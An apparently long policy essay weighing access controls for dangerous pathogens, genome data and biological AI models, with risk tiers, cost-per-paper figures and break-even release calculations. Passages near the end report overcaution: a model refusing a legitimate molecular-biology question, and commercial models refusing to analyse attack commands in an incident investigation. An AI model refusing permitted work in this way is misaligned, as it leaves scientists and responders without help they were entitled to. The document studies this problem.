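In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from ATCC, the repository in Furman and Stern's study. ATCC supplied only established laboratories, so Harris faxed false details on a forged letterhead. ATCC approved his account. Its staff became suspicious when he phoned to complain about the wait and described his planned experiments. Police later found the vials unopened in his car. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, because no law prohibited him from acquiring the bacteria.

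Morse (2015) tells this story in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* and explains the rules that resulted. Morse worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and co-chaired the committee that planned them. A 1996 law required the government to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, which became known as select agents. From April 1997, anyone who sent or received one of the 42 items on the list had to register with the CDC. Congress also required the rules to keep these materials available for legitimate research and education.

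The 1997 rules covered only transfers. After someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the bacteria. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had not sent or received anthrax since April 1997 did not have to be on it.

Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended registration to anyone who possessed a select agent. They also barred certain people from access, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Anyone else who needs it must give fingerprints and pass a federal security check. By the end of 2012, the programme had more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved people.

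At first the same controls applied to every agent on the list, which made it harder to study the less dangerous ones. After a 2010 executive order, the government placed 13 agents in a top tier with stricter security, including continuing checks on staff. One reason for those checks was that the spores in the 2001 letters had apparently come from a federal laboratory, and vetting outsiders offers little protection against someone who already has access.

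It is hard to tell how much misuse the rules have prevented without comparable figures from before they took effect. The record under the rules is good. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents and none of theft. The only confirmed loss was one of 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. But people with some training can isolate many of the listed agents from nature, so any control on laboratories can give only limited protection.

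### Research on anthrax and Ebola after 2001

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) measured how research changed under the stricter rules. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the rules didn't cover, as a control. They also looked up each field's funding in federal databases.

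Both regulated fields grew, producing more papers a year from more authors at more organisations, and research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. But funding grew faster than the number of papers. The table converts the study's figures, as Morse gives them, into the cost per paper.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Change in cost per paper |
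|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 to $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 to $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 to $59,000 |

The cost per paper rose 5.7-fold for anthrax, 2.3-fold for Ebola and 1.5-fold for the control. Dividing by the control's rise, as a rough difference-in-differences, leaves a rise of 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

The rules can't account for all of the fall in papers per dollar. Morse points out that the study did not adjust for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal studies in high-security laboratories. The sudden increase in funding may also have contributed, because a new laboratory spends money for years before it publishes much. *Klebsiella* research had no such increase, so comparing against it doesn't correct for this effect.

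Interviews suggest that the rules caused some of the increase. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said that every researcher she spoke to complained about paperwork, and some said their work took twice as long. Grant also spoke to Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, for *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Hensley waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter the highest-security laboratory, but by the time of the study a new colleague needed six to nine months to get into any containment laboratory. The Army had added its own rules, so other institutions may have been quicker.

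The results on collaboration are harder to interpret. US scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues after 2002. They wrote fewer such papers on anthrax, but only in research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. If the rules on handling such bacteria were responsible, the decline should have appeared in research that used them.

The number of new authors entering the two fields rose, with no similar influx in *Klebsiella* research. More authors also left, and Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees. Strict vetting is therefore compatible with an influx of new people, at least when a government spends heavily to attract them. It is unknown how many more would have come under lighter rules.

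Paper counts also leave out work that never began. For *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies*, Berger (2018) spoke with institutions and researchers to identify such losses, such as abandoned projects and missed training opportunities. Still, in a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents, and they rated the security check as the most effective part of the rules.

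### Waiting for human genome data

Controls on human genome data exist to protect the privacy of the people who provided it. To get access, a researcher describes a project, a committee reviews it, and the researcher's institution signs an agreement on how to use the data. Developers of risky AI models are considering a similar procedure to guard against a different danger.

*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes the experience of Treehouse, a childhood cancer project at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Treehouse compares a child's tumour with more than 11,000 others, almost all from public repositories. A straightforward application took two to three months. Once the team had identified the data it wanted, getting access and preparing the files took five to six months on average. Most agreements lasted a year, so the team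 also had to track reports and renewals. Data from Canada required approval from the country's finance ministry.

Some of the delay came from poor labelling, which open access would not have fixed. But controlled access made labelling errors waste more time. Treehouse once waited a few months for permission, then discovered that the files contained the wrong type of data. With an open repository, the team could have found that out in an afternoon. Learned and colleagues conclude that the process disadvantages small, poorly funded projects.

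Treehouse's experience was fairly typical. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* surveyed 80 people who had obtained data from dbGaP, the main NIH repository for controlled genome data. On their first application, 30 waited less than three months and another 30 waited three to four. Anyone who gave up before getting data would not be among the 80, so the survey can't show how many researchers the process deterred.

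Waiting times for access range from days to months. An NIH committee typically answers requests for the data behind *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* within several weeks. The Netherlands Cancer Institute tells researchers to allow four to six months for the patient records behind *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers*. Google DeepMind aims to answer requests for AlphaFold 3's weights within days, so an application process doesn't have to take months.

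Evidence on how much research these controls prevent is weak. *An open access pilot freely sharing cancer genomic data from participants* states that researchers use controlled data less often than open data, but the two kinds of data also differ in other ways. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* criticises a comparison between the number of people who viewed an open project's website and the number of research projects approved to use a controlled database. Viewing a website takes much less commitment than starting a project, so the gap would have been large even if both sources had been equally easy to use.

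### Checks on people who order DNA

Companies that make custom DNA screen both their customers and the sequences they order. Carter and Butchello explain that if a sequence is harmless, good practice is to confirm that the customer belongs to an institution. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company looks into the customer's identity, scientific background and plans. It often also asks for a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

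Carter and Butchello model their proposals for AI tools on these checks. They recommend somewhat less checking, even for the riskiest tools, because an AI tool provides only a prediction or a design, while a DNA company ships physical material.

DNA companies and the experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello worry that signs of legitimacy, such as a well-known employer, unfairly favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. This is an informed judgement, but they give no figures on how many honest customers companies delay or turn away.

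### Four risk levels for AI tools

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, published a framework by Carter and Butchello that sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. The checks on users depend on both the risk level and the form of access.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
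| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory testing | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | As for level 2, with a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and tested with new laboratory data | As for level 2, with a specific project that needs the tool | As for level 2, with a reason to use the tool |

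To confirm that a user has a legitimate affiliation, a developer would check an email address or phone number and the user's connection to a relevant institution or group. To accept a user's reason for using a tool, the developer would also confirm the person's identity, perhaps by video call, and look for evidence of scientific work, such as publications. To approve a specific project, the developer would look at grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

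At level 2 and above, API users face the checks that recipients of the full model would face at the level below. These lighter checks make sense only if the provider monitors use, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

The level 1 example closely resembles AlphaFold 3, so the framework would give little security reason to restrict AlphaFold 3's weights. Level 2 includes broad genome models. Evo 2 fits that description, and its developers released everything without checking users.

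The hardest step may be deciding which level a tool belongs to. The six organisations in Carter and Butchello's case studies mostly judged risk case by case, with little guidance. The framework moves a tool to a higher level if it uses new experimental data, works across many organisms or produces designs unlike anything in nature. Those qualities also make a tool valuable to science, so the strictest checks are likely to apply to some of the tools researchers most want.

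Checks cost money too. A US national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that it had the staff, computers and lawyers to run managed access. Smaller organisations worried about hosting and legal fees, and an academic group may lose the only person who knows how to review applications. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for shared platforms so that developers don't each have to build their own system.

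### Five levels for data

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply a similar approach to the data that developers use to train models. Their Biosecurity Data Levels, published in February 2026, run from 0 to 4:

- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.
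- Level 2 covers data that link animal viruses to traits such as the ability to infect new species.
- Level 3 covers data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment.
- Level 4 covers data on altered viruses that spread, cause disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains.

Users of level 1 data would have managed access, and the data provider would log their activity. Level 2 would add proof of identity, and level 3 would require approval for a particular use. Level 4 would require advance screening and could involve facial recognition. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in an enclave like those used for health records. The enclave would prevent them from taking out the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, so nobody could release such a model openly.

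The restrictions would not apply to data on a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because scientists everywhere need to share results quickly during one. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the same rules for private companies and government-funded scientists, whereas many US research rules apply only to institutions that take federal money.

### Managed access in use

Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) have already released research in tiers. Microsoft researchers had found that some AI-generated sequences could get past DNA screening. The team decided that some of the study's data and tools could help people evade screening, so it published the paper in *Science* and limited access to the riskier files. Journals usually expect authors to share everything behind a paper, but this arrangement let the team publish without doing so.

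One of Carter and Butchello's case studies describes an unnamed international organisation with tools from a similar study. The organisation was considering checking each applicant's identity, connection to the life sciences and reason for asking, then requiring a signed agreement with terms that depended on the files requested. Each application would take staff time, and the agreements would probably need a lawyer.

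OpenAI uses managed access for GPT‑Rosalind, a commercial model for life sciences research. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April for approved business customers in the United States. In September the company ended the trial phase and made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from October.

In some ways OpenAI's criteria are stricter than those Carter and Butchello would set for API users even at level 4, because applicants need an employer with its own compliance and security arrangements. A scientist between jobs or a two-person start-up could struggle to qualify. OpenAI has removed one obstacle by offering organisations without a business account a workspace that OpenAI manages.

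Scientists who don't qualify for GPT-Rosalind may not lose much. On tests that OpenAI designed, it scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, compared with 25.1% for the general model GPT-5.5. In genomics the scores were 21.6% and 20.4%, and on laboratory problems they were 63.2% and 55.8%. OpenAI also lets everyone use the software that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Because these scientists have a close substitute, vetting for GPT-Rosalind probably hinders research less than the same vetting would for a model without one.

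### Newcomers and institutional checks

Much of the increase in the mouse study came from scientists and institutions new to a given mouse. Vetting tends to rely on signs that an applicant already belongs to the field, such as publications, a grant or a colleague who can confirm the project. If vetting keeps newcomers out, it could remove much of the benefit of access while admitting people who would have done similar work anyway.

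One of Carter and Butchello's case studies shows how this can happen without formal exclusion. A small foundation shares data sets for training biological AI tools with partners who request access by email. It has seen no need for formal checks so far because it mostly works with people it already knows. But a stranger with a good idea may never learn that the data are available.

However, most of the newcomers in the mouse study had worked in science before and were new only to a particular mouse. The study's author figures count senior authors, who usually run a laboratory and would easily pass an affiliation check. The NIH agreements also included a light check, since they covered non-profit research and required a one-page form. The rise among newcomers happened under those terms, so the mouse evidence gives little reason to oppose simple registration.

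Approval for specific projects is a greater concern, because a scientist who is curious about an unfamiliar tool may not have a grant or a clear plan, and may need to try the tool before writing a plan. Delay is also a barrier. A student with a ten-week summer project can't use a model that takes three months to obtain, even if the committee is fair.

Carter and Butchello's interviewees suggested several ways to keep access fair. Many thought simple registration could reduce risk without burdening users much. Free or cheap hosted access would help people who lack both computers and credentials, and under the framework it would also spare them some checks. One interviewee wanted a person to review applications, because an automated system may reject a scientist whose institution it doesn't recognise, while a person can accept a reasonable explanation.

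The Harris case also supports human review. His forged letterhead satisfied ATCC's account check, but a phone conversation exposed him. But human reviewers are slow and can be inconsistent. Bloomfield and colleagues note that scientists have found some NIH decisions on genome data arbitrary or obscure and have had little chance to appeal. They propose guaranteed response times and appeals to a neutral body. Some of their technical controls could make access harder for newcomers. One, which recognises users by how they type and move the cursor, requires months of records on each person.

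Registration can also deter people even if the reviewer is fair. One interviewee said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Scientists abroad might distrust a platform run by the US government.

Even an accurate check will turn away many more honest people than dangerous ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a model and five of them intend harm. If the check stops four of the five and wrongly rejects 3% of the others, it turns away about 300 honest applicants, or 75 for each dangerous one it stops. That may be justified for a level 4 tool that could help someone cause an epidemic, but not for a tool that predicts protein shapes.

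### Where rejected users go

Another objection to managed access is that people who can't get a supervised model will use an unsupervised one. Lewis and colleagues describe an older version of this worry, that censorship drives risky research underground, where nobody can see it or correct mistakes. With AI models, the switch could take a few minutes, because a user whom one provider rejects can download an open model and run it unmonitored.

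The strength of this objection depends on whether users can get an equivalent tool elsewhere. Most of the tools in the Global Risk Index's group of highest concern were already fully open, so vetting users of a similar new tool would mainly inconvenience honest people and deprive the provider of information about dishonest ones, who could use an open tool instead. But if the restricted model can do something that no open model can, rejected users have no equivalent substitute.

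Developers can reduce the problem by offering rejected applicants more limited access. Someone who can't have the weights might use an API, and someone who doesn't qualify for a specialised model might use a general one from the same company. This keeps more people on systems that a provider can monitor. EvolutionaryScale instead offered its main ESM3 protein model through an API and openly released a smaller version for academic research. The company can't supervise users of the smaller version, but the model they have is less capable.

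### Measuring the effects of vetting

Neither Carter and Butchello nor Bloomfield and colleagues estimate how much research or misuse their schemes would prevent. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcements about GPT-Rosalind how many organisations it has turned down. The providers of vetted models are best placed to supply such figures. They could publish the number of applications, decision times and the rejection rate for different kinds of institution, without naming anyone. A follow-up survey of rejected applicants could show whether they had dropped the project or found another tool.

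Providers could also test whether their checks catch people like Harris by having a security team submit 100 applications with forged credentials and count how many succeed. This would show whether a determined person could get past the checks, but not how many real attackers the checks deter.

Economists could estimate the research lost to access restrictions by using changes in who is eligible. Organisations outside the United States could not get GPT-Rosalind when it launched, while similar US organisations could. If research at foreign organisations lagged until they became eligible and then caught up, the restriction would be a likely cause. But the gap lasted only a few months, and OpenAI updated the model during that time. Many of its customers are drug companies, so a study would need data on patents or drug projects as well as papers.

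## Four release decisions worked through

Developers have to choose access terms before anyone has measured how much vetting reduces research or how much openness increases misuse. They can still work out which of these measurements would change their decision.

### How much risk a gain in research can justify

The figures in this calculation are invented, except for the mouse estimate. Suppose research with a model is worth $200 million a year under restricted access. Citations rose by about 30% after the mouse agreements, but part of that rise may reflect a better supply of animals or scientists switching from other projects. So assume that opening the model would raise citations by half as much, or 15%. If each extra citation is worth as much as an existing one, opening the model would add $30 million a year.

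Now suppose that the worst misuse of the model would cost $1 trillion. Openness breaks even at:

added yearly probability = ($200 million × 0.15) ÷ $1 trillion = 0.00003

If opening the model raises the yearly chance of the catastrophe by less than 3 in 100,000, the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the sum | Gain per year | Break-even added probability, per 100,000 a year |
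|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | 3 |
| Openness adds 5% | $10 million | 1 |
| Openness adds 30%, the full mouse estimate | $60 million | 6 |
| Restricted use is worth $20 million | $3 million | 0.3 |
| Restricted use is worth $2 billion | $300 million | 30 |
| The loss is $1 billion | $30 million | 3,000 |
| The loss is $10 trillion | $30 million | 0.3 |

The $10 trillion row is not extreme. Righetti's averages imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At $10 million per death, roughly the value US regulators use, the loss would be $14 trillion.

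The mouse estimate hardly matters to the decision about a dangerous model. If openness adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Openness would have to increase research by 500% to make up for that, and even the top of the range for Cre-lox mice is only 84%. The mouse estimate could change the decision only if the added risk were between about 1 and 6 in 100,000, and nobody can measure it that precisely. Righetti's range for expected deaths in his higher-risk scenario, for example, spans a factor of about 250.

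The calculation also assumes that the gain lasts as long as the risk. If newer models eliminate the gain after three years but copies of the old model stay dangerous for ten, the total gain is $90 million and the break-even probability falls to 0.9 in 100,000 a year.

### A protein structure predictor

Misuse barely affects the calculation for a model like AlphaFold 3, which belongs at or near the lowest of Carter and Butchello's risk levels. If openness adds 1 in 100 million to the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, compared with a gain of $30 million.

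The main risk is then that the developer builds less. Suppose opening the model makes a company 10 percentage points less likely to build a successor worth $200 million a year, an expected loss of $20 million a year. If openness adds 15% to research, the gain exceeds that loss by $10 million a year. If it adds only 5%, the gain is $10 million less than the loss. The mouse estimate can therefore determine whether opening the model is worthwhile. If a grant or charity pays for the model, the successor doesn't depend on sales, and almost any increase in research justifies openness.

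The mouse agreements are the most relevant biological evidence because AlphaFold 3's terms, like DuPont's, exclude people who could otherwise use the tool. But the condition about alternatives fails. Laboratories had few lawful substitutes for DuPont's mice, whereas several open models now outperform AlphaFold 3. Opening AlphaFold 3 today might therefore add 1% to research instead of 15%. That would still be worth $2 million a year in this example, far more than the expected harm, but it might not outweigh even a small drop in the company's willingness to build new models. There is also less evidence about companies, the main group that AlphaFold 3's terms exclude.

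For a structure predictor funded by the public or a charity, the best choice is to release open weights and allow commercial use. The developer should also publish a free database of predictions, since the AlphaFold 2 studies support releasing predictions more directly than releasing weights. A company that paid for its own model can reasonably keep commercial rights for a while to recover its costs, but it should not present this as a safety measure.

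### A broad genome model trained without human viruses

Scientists want to adapt models like Evo 2 to new species and new kinds of data, much as they crossed Cre-lox mice to make new strains. The Cre-lox result is therefore relevant, as are the adapted versions of AlphaGenome that appeared soon after its weights were released.

The barriers to access aren't similar, so one condition for applying the mouse evidence isn't met. Many biologists can't run a model with 40 billion weights even if the licence is free, so open weights alone would probably add less than the mouse agreements did. A free API or a smaller version of the model could reach more of these biologists.

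Relying on citations is also a problem because they don't show whether users have restored abilities that the developer tried to leave out by filtering the training data. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this safeguard on open protein models. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering weakened the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but that fine-tuning may undo the protection. It adds that developers have sometimes given filtering as a reason to release weights.

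The break-even calculation shows why it matters whether filtering withstands fine-tuning. If releasing an unfiltered genome model would add 20 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, filtering that removes 90% of that risk leaves 2 in 100,000, just below the break-even point of 3 in 100,000. If fine-tuning undoes much of the protection, so that filtering removes only half the risk, 10 in 100,000 remains, and the expected loss from open release far exceeds the benefit. Raising the research gain from 15% to 30% would not reverse that result.

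A developer should therefore try to undo its filtering before releasing the weights. If the model can then do little that existing open models can't, releasing the weights is defensible. Evo 2's weights are already public, so restricting a similar model would prevent little misuse.

For a much more capable successor, it would be safer to start with an open API and give the weights only to registered users. Carter and Butchello suggest a licence for such models that lets recipients share them only with other identifiable, legitimate users. The developer would also have to withhold the training data or the code, unless almost nobody else could afford to train the model.

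### Whom withholding delays

Withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formalises this in a mathematical model of dual-use AI releases. It has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; defenders, who use AI to protect others; and opportunistic misusers, who would act only if access were easy.

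Each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model gives the group an ability worth q, immediate release adds, on average:

q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunistic misusers rarely look for substitutes, so their λ can be close to zero. The table shows what release adds at three points in time if the model is equally useful to every group.

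| Group | Average wait for a substitute | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 0.79q | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 0.84q | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Opportunistic misusers | Very long | Nearly q | Nearly q | Nearly q |

After a year, release has helped defenders more than it has helped sophisticated adversaries, because the adversaries were more likely to have found a substitute without it. For example, a state might have stolen the weights or bought access through an intermediary, while a small public health laboratory would have had no substitute.

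Commey stresses that this isn't an argument for release. If each unit of ability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in a misuser's, then after one year release has added 0.50q of protection and 1.39q of potential harm, most of it from opportunistic misusers. For protection to equal harm, a unit of ability would have to prevent about 2.8 times as much harm as it causes, before counting any harm from being unable to recall the weights. The ordering can also reverse if defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2, in which case release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

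The rates are illustrative, and Commey did not estimate them from data. The model assumes that a developer can commit to a release plan, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that each group's rate is constant and independent of the others'. In the baseline, everyone can use the weights as soon as they are public. Someone has to put a value on catastrophic losses before the model can rank the options.

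The assumption of independence fits biology poorly, because substitutes often become available to everyone at once. When Chai Discovery released an open alternative to AlphaFold 3, anyone could download it. If another developer is about to release an equivalent openly, opportunistic misusers will soon have it, so "nearly q" overstates what the first release adds for them.

Commey also compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders before public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. With the baseline numbers, the head start does slightly better than open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards are best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

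These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The model is more useful for identifying what to find out, such as how long each group would wait for a substitute, than for choosing a policy.

### A predictor of pathogen properties trained on new laboratory data

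A developer might train a model on data from experiments that nobody else has done, to predict how changes to a virus affect its ability to spread or escape immunity. The model could help scientists choose vaccine targets and recognise dangerous variants early. Carter and Butchello would place it at or near their highest risk level, partly because new experimental data can give a model abilities that no other model has.

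For the same reason, the research gain from openness could be large. The Cre-lox agreement is the closest match among the mouse studies, because scientists had no good alternative source. The comparison fails on the outcome measured, because an increase in citations would not show whether someone had used the model to make a virus more dangerous. The studies of select agents are better evidence because they concern dangerous materials and show that research can continue under strict controls, though perhaps at a higher cost per paper.

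Even a very large research gain would not justify open weights if the model substantially increased the risk of an epidemic. The highest estimate in the cell-line study was a 135% increase in citations. A gain of that size on $200 million of research would be worth $270 million a year and raise the break-even probability to 27 in 100,000. In Righetti's scenario, AI enables many more people to produce a virus, which raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 850 in 100,000. The expected harm of open release would therefore exceed its benefit if it caused more than about 3% of that increase. The comparison is loose because a predictor on its own does not teach laboratory skills.

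In Commey's terms, a model without substitutes has a low λ for every group, so releasing it adds nearly the full q to each group. Withholding it delays adversaries, unlike withholding a copy of something already public.

A head start for defenders is more promising, but only if they can act in time. Commey calculates the chance that a defender puts protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before public release:

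μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversary's rate and T is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's baseline, deployment takes about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. Commey's examples come mainly from cybersecurity, where protection may be a software patch. If the protection is a vaccine that takes two years on average, the chance falls to 26%. If adversaries also have few substitutes (λ = 0.2), a five-year head start succeeds 69% of the time. For this kind of model, a short delay before open release may therefore achieve little.

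The most defensible terms would give vetted scientists an API and allow access to the weights only for specific projects, on protected computers that prevent downloads. Carter and Butchello recommend treating peer review and attempts to reproduce results as legitimate reasons for access. A journal's reviewers could then test the model without its developer publishing it. Because an API takes time to build, Carter and Butchello also advise developers to plan, while still designing a high-risk tool, how they will share it.

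The developer would also have to protect the laboratory data. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that an international group of over 100 researchers wants stricter protection for sensitive biological data that AI developers train on. The paper describing the model could also weaken the restrictions, because an AI agent might be able to rebuild the model from it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate a biological tool from limited public information, and AISI expects them to improve. An agent that could reproduce the code would still lack the unpublished measurements, so the data may be the most important thing to withhold for this model.

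### A general reasoning model tuned for biology

The biological studies are least useful for deciding how to release a language model such as GPT-Rosalind, which can read papers, analyse data and plan experiments. A mouse strain is a tool for particular experiments, but a reasoning model can help scientists and non-scientists with almost any task. The condition about users is therefore not met, because we can't use evidence on how academics respond to freely available mice to predict what the general public would do with such a model.

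The studies still support one warning about eligibility rules, which can exclude the kind of newcomers who did much of the extra research on the mice. Axios names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, all well-established organisations, among GPT-Rosalind's first customers.

The alternatives are also very different from those in the mouse study. A scientist who can't use GPT-Rosalind can use a general model that does almost as well on OpenAI's tests. General models can also now do some work that once needed specialised tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that these models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Restricting only the version tuned for biology would do little good if the general model had the same dangerous abilities.

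Open-weight models are another alternative. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test by two researchers. One of them, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked several models about a method that removes human cells and DNA from patients' samples so that scientists can study the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all four open-weight models answered. Quick gave the two best answers 85%, and one of those answers cost five cents. This was a single question, graded by the person who wrote it, so it can't show how often models refuse legitimate requests, but it does show how easily a scientist can switch to another model after a refusal.

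Refusals can matter more in an emergency. Commey describes how Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by AI agents. Commercial models refused to analyse real attack commands, so the company finished the investigation with an open-weight model on its own computers. A public health laboratory studying an outbreak could face the same problem. Commey suggests giving such organisations a vetted model to run themselves, or creating an emergency mode for identified responders, with logs that a reviewer can check later.

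Withholding the weights achieves less the sooner substitutes arrive. Commey cites AISI tests from July 2026 in which the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap were similar in biology, withholding the weights would delay misuse by months rather than years. But the gap could be different, and even a few months may be valuable if the model is the first to have a dangerous ability.

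Filtering the training data might make open weights safer. The University of Oxford describes an experiment in which researchers left dangerous knowledge out of a language model's training. According to Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further attempts to train it. That is more encouraging than AISI's result for protein models. But a model tuned for biology needs to know a lot about the subject, so developers may struggle to remove enough dangerous knowledge without making the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

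For the most capable models, an API is therefore easier to defend than open weights. Everyone could use the general model, with checks on risky requests, while vetted scientists could use a version that refuses less. People with legitimate questions should have a quick way to appeal a refusal. Open weights become defensible if comparable weights are already public, or if tests show that the model adds little to what people can do without it.

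Developers still need to test the models they give to vetted users. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers' risk evaluations have covered trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases. This gap is serious if vetted users receive a version with weaker safeguards.

### Opening a model in stages

A developer who is unsure about a model can release it in stages, such as an API for vetted users, then an API for everyone, then open weights. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published its largest version 264 days later. It first offered GPT-Rosalind to approved US businesses and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide about five months later, but has not released the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, offered Kimi K3 through an API and published the weights 11 days later, which left little time to learn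 from how people used it.

Starting with restricted access makes sense because the developer can open the model later but can't reverse an open release. While the model is behind an API, the developer can see what people ask for, which requests get past its safeguards and how often it refuses legitimate work. NTIA notes that developers of open models generally don't have this information.

An invented example shows what this information could be worth. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case releasing its weights gains $30 million a year, and a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing them loses $200 million a year. Releasing the weights immediately has an expected value of −$16 million a year (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200). If a year behind an API would reveal whether the model is safe, the developer could wait and release the weights only if it is. Waiting has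 an expected value of zero in the first year and $24 million a year afterwards (0.8 × 30), which is better than releasing the weights immediately or never releasing them.

Waiting is less attractive if the model is probably safe. With a 5% chance of danger, immediate release is worth $18.5 million a year. Waiting is worth nothing in the first year and $28.5 million a year after that. Waiting therefore takes almost three years to catch up, and many AI models are out of date by then.

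The example also assumes that the developer learns the truth in a year, which is optimistic. Offering the model through an API lets the developer see how people use it with its safeguards in place, but not what they could do after fine-tuning it. To find that out, the developer itself has to try fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes, as OpenAI did before releasing the weights of gpt-oss. Rare misuse may also never appear in the logs. If waiting is unlikely to reveal anything that would change the decision, its only benefit is that the release happens later.

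Delaying a release also holds back research. At $30 million a year, the seven months between AlphaGenome's API and its weights would have cost $17.5 million in lost research. The loss could be larger if research fails to catch up afterwards, as seems to have happened with Celera's genes. Delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped scientists respond to an epidemic. Being able to open a model later is therefore a reason to wait only when the information or protection gained is worth more than the lost research.

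A temporary restriction can also become permanent, because a company may have other reasons to keep a model closed long after the safety reasons no longer apply. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue and gives it data on its users, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

One remedy is to announce in advance what would lead to the next stage. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing each decision about open weights on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. Commey lists events that should prompt a new review, including the release of comparable weights elsewhere, a large fall in the cost of running models and evidence that users have removed safeguards. A developer could also set a date by which it will either release the weights or publish its reasons for waiting. The deadline would make an indefinite delay harder without forcing the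 developer to release a model that had failed its tests.
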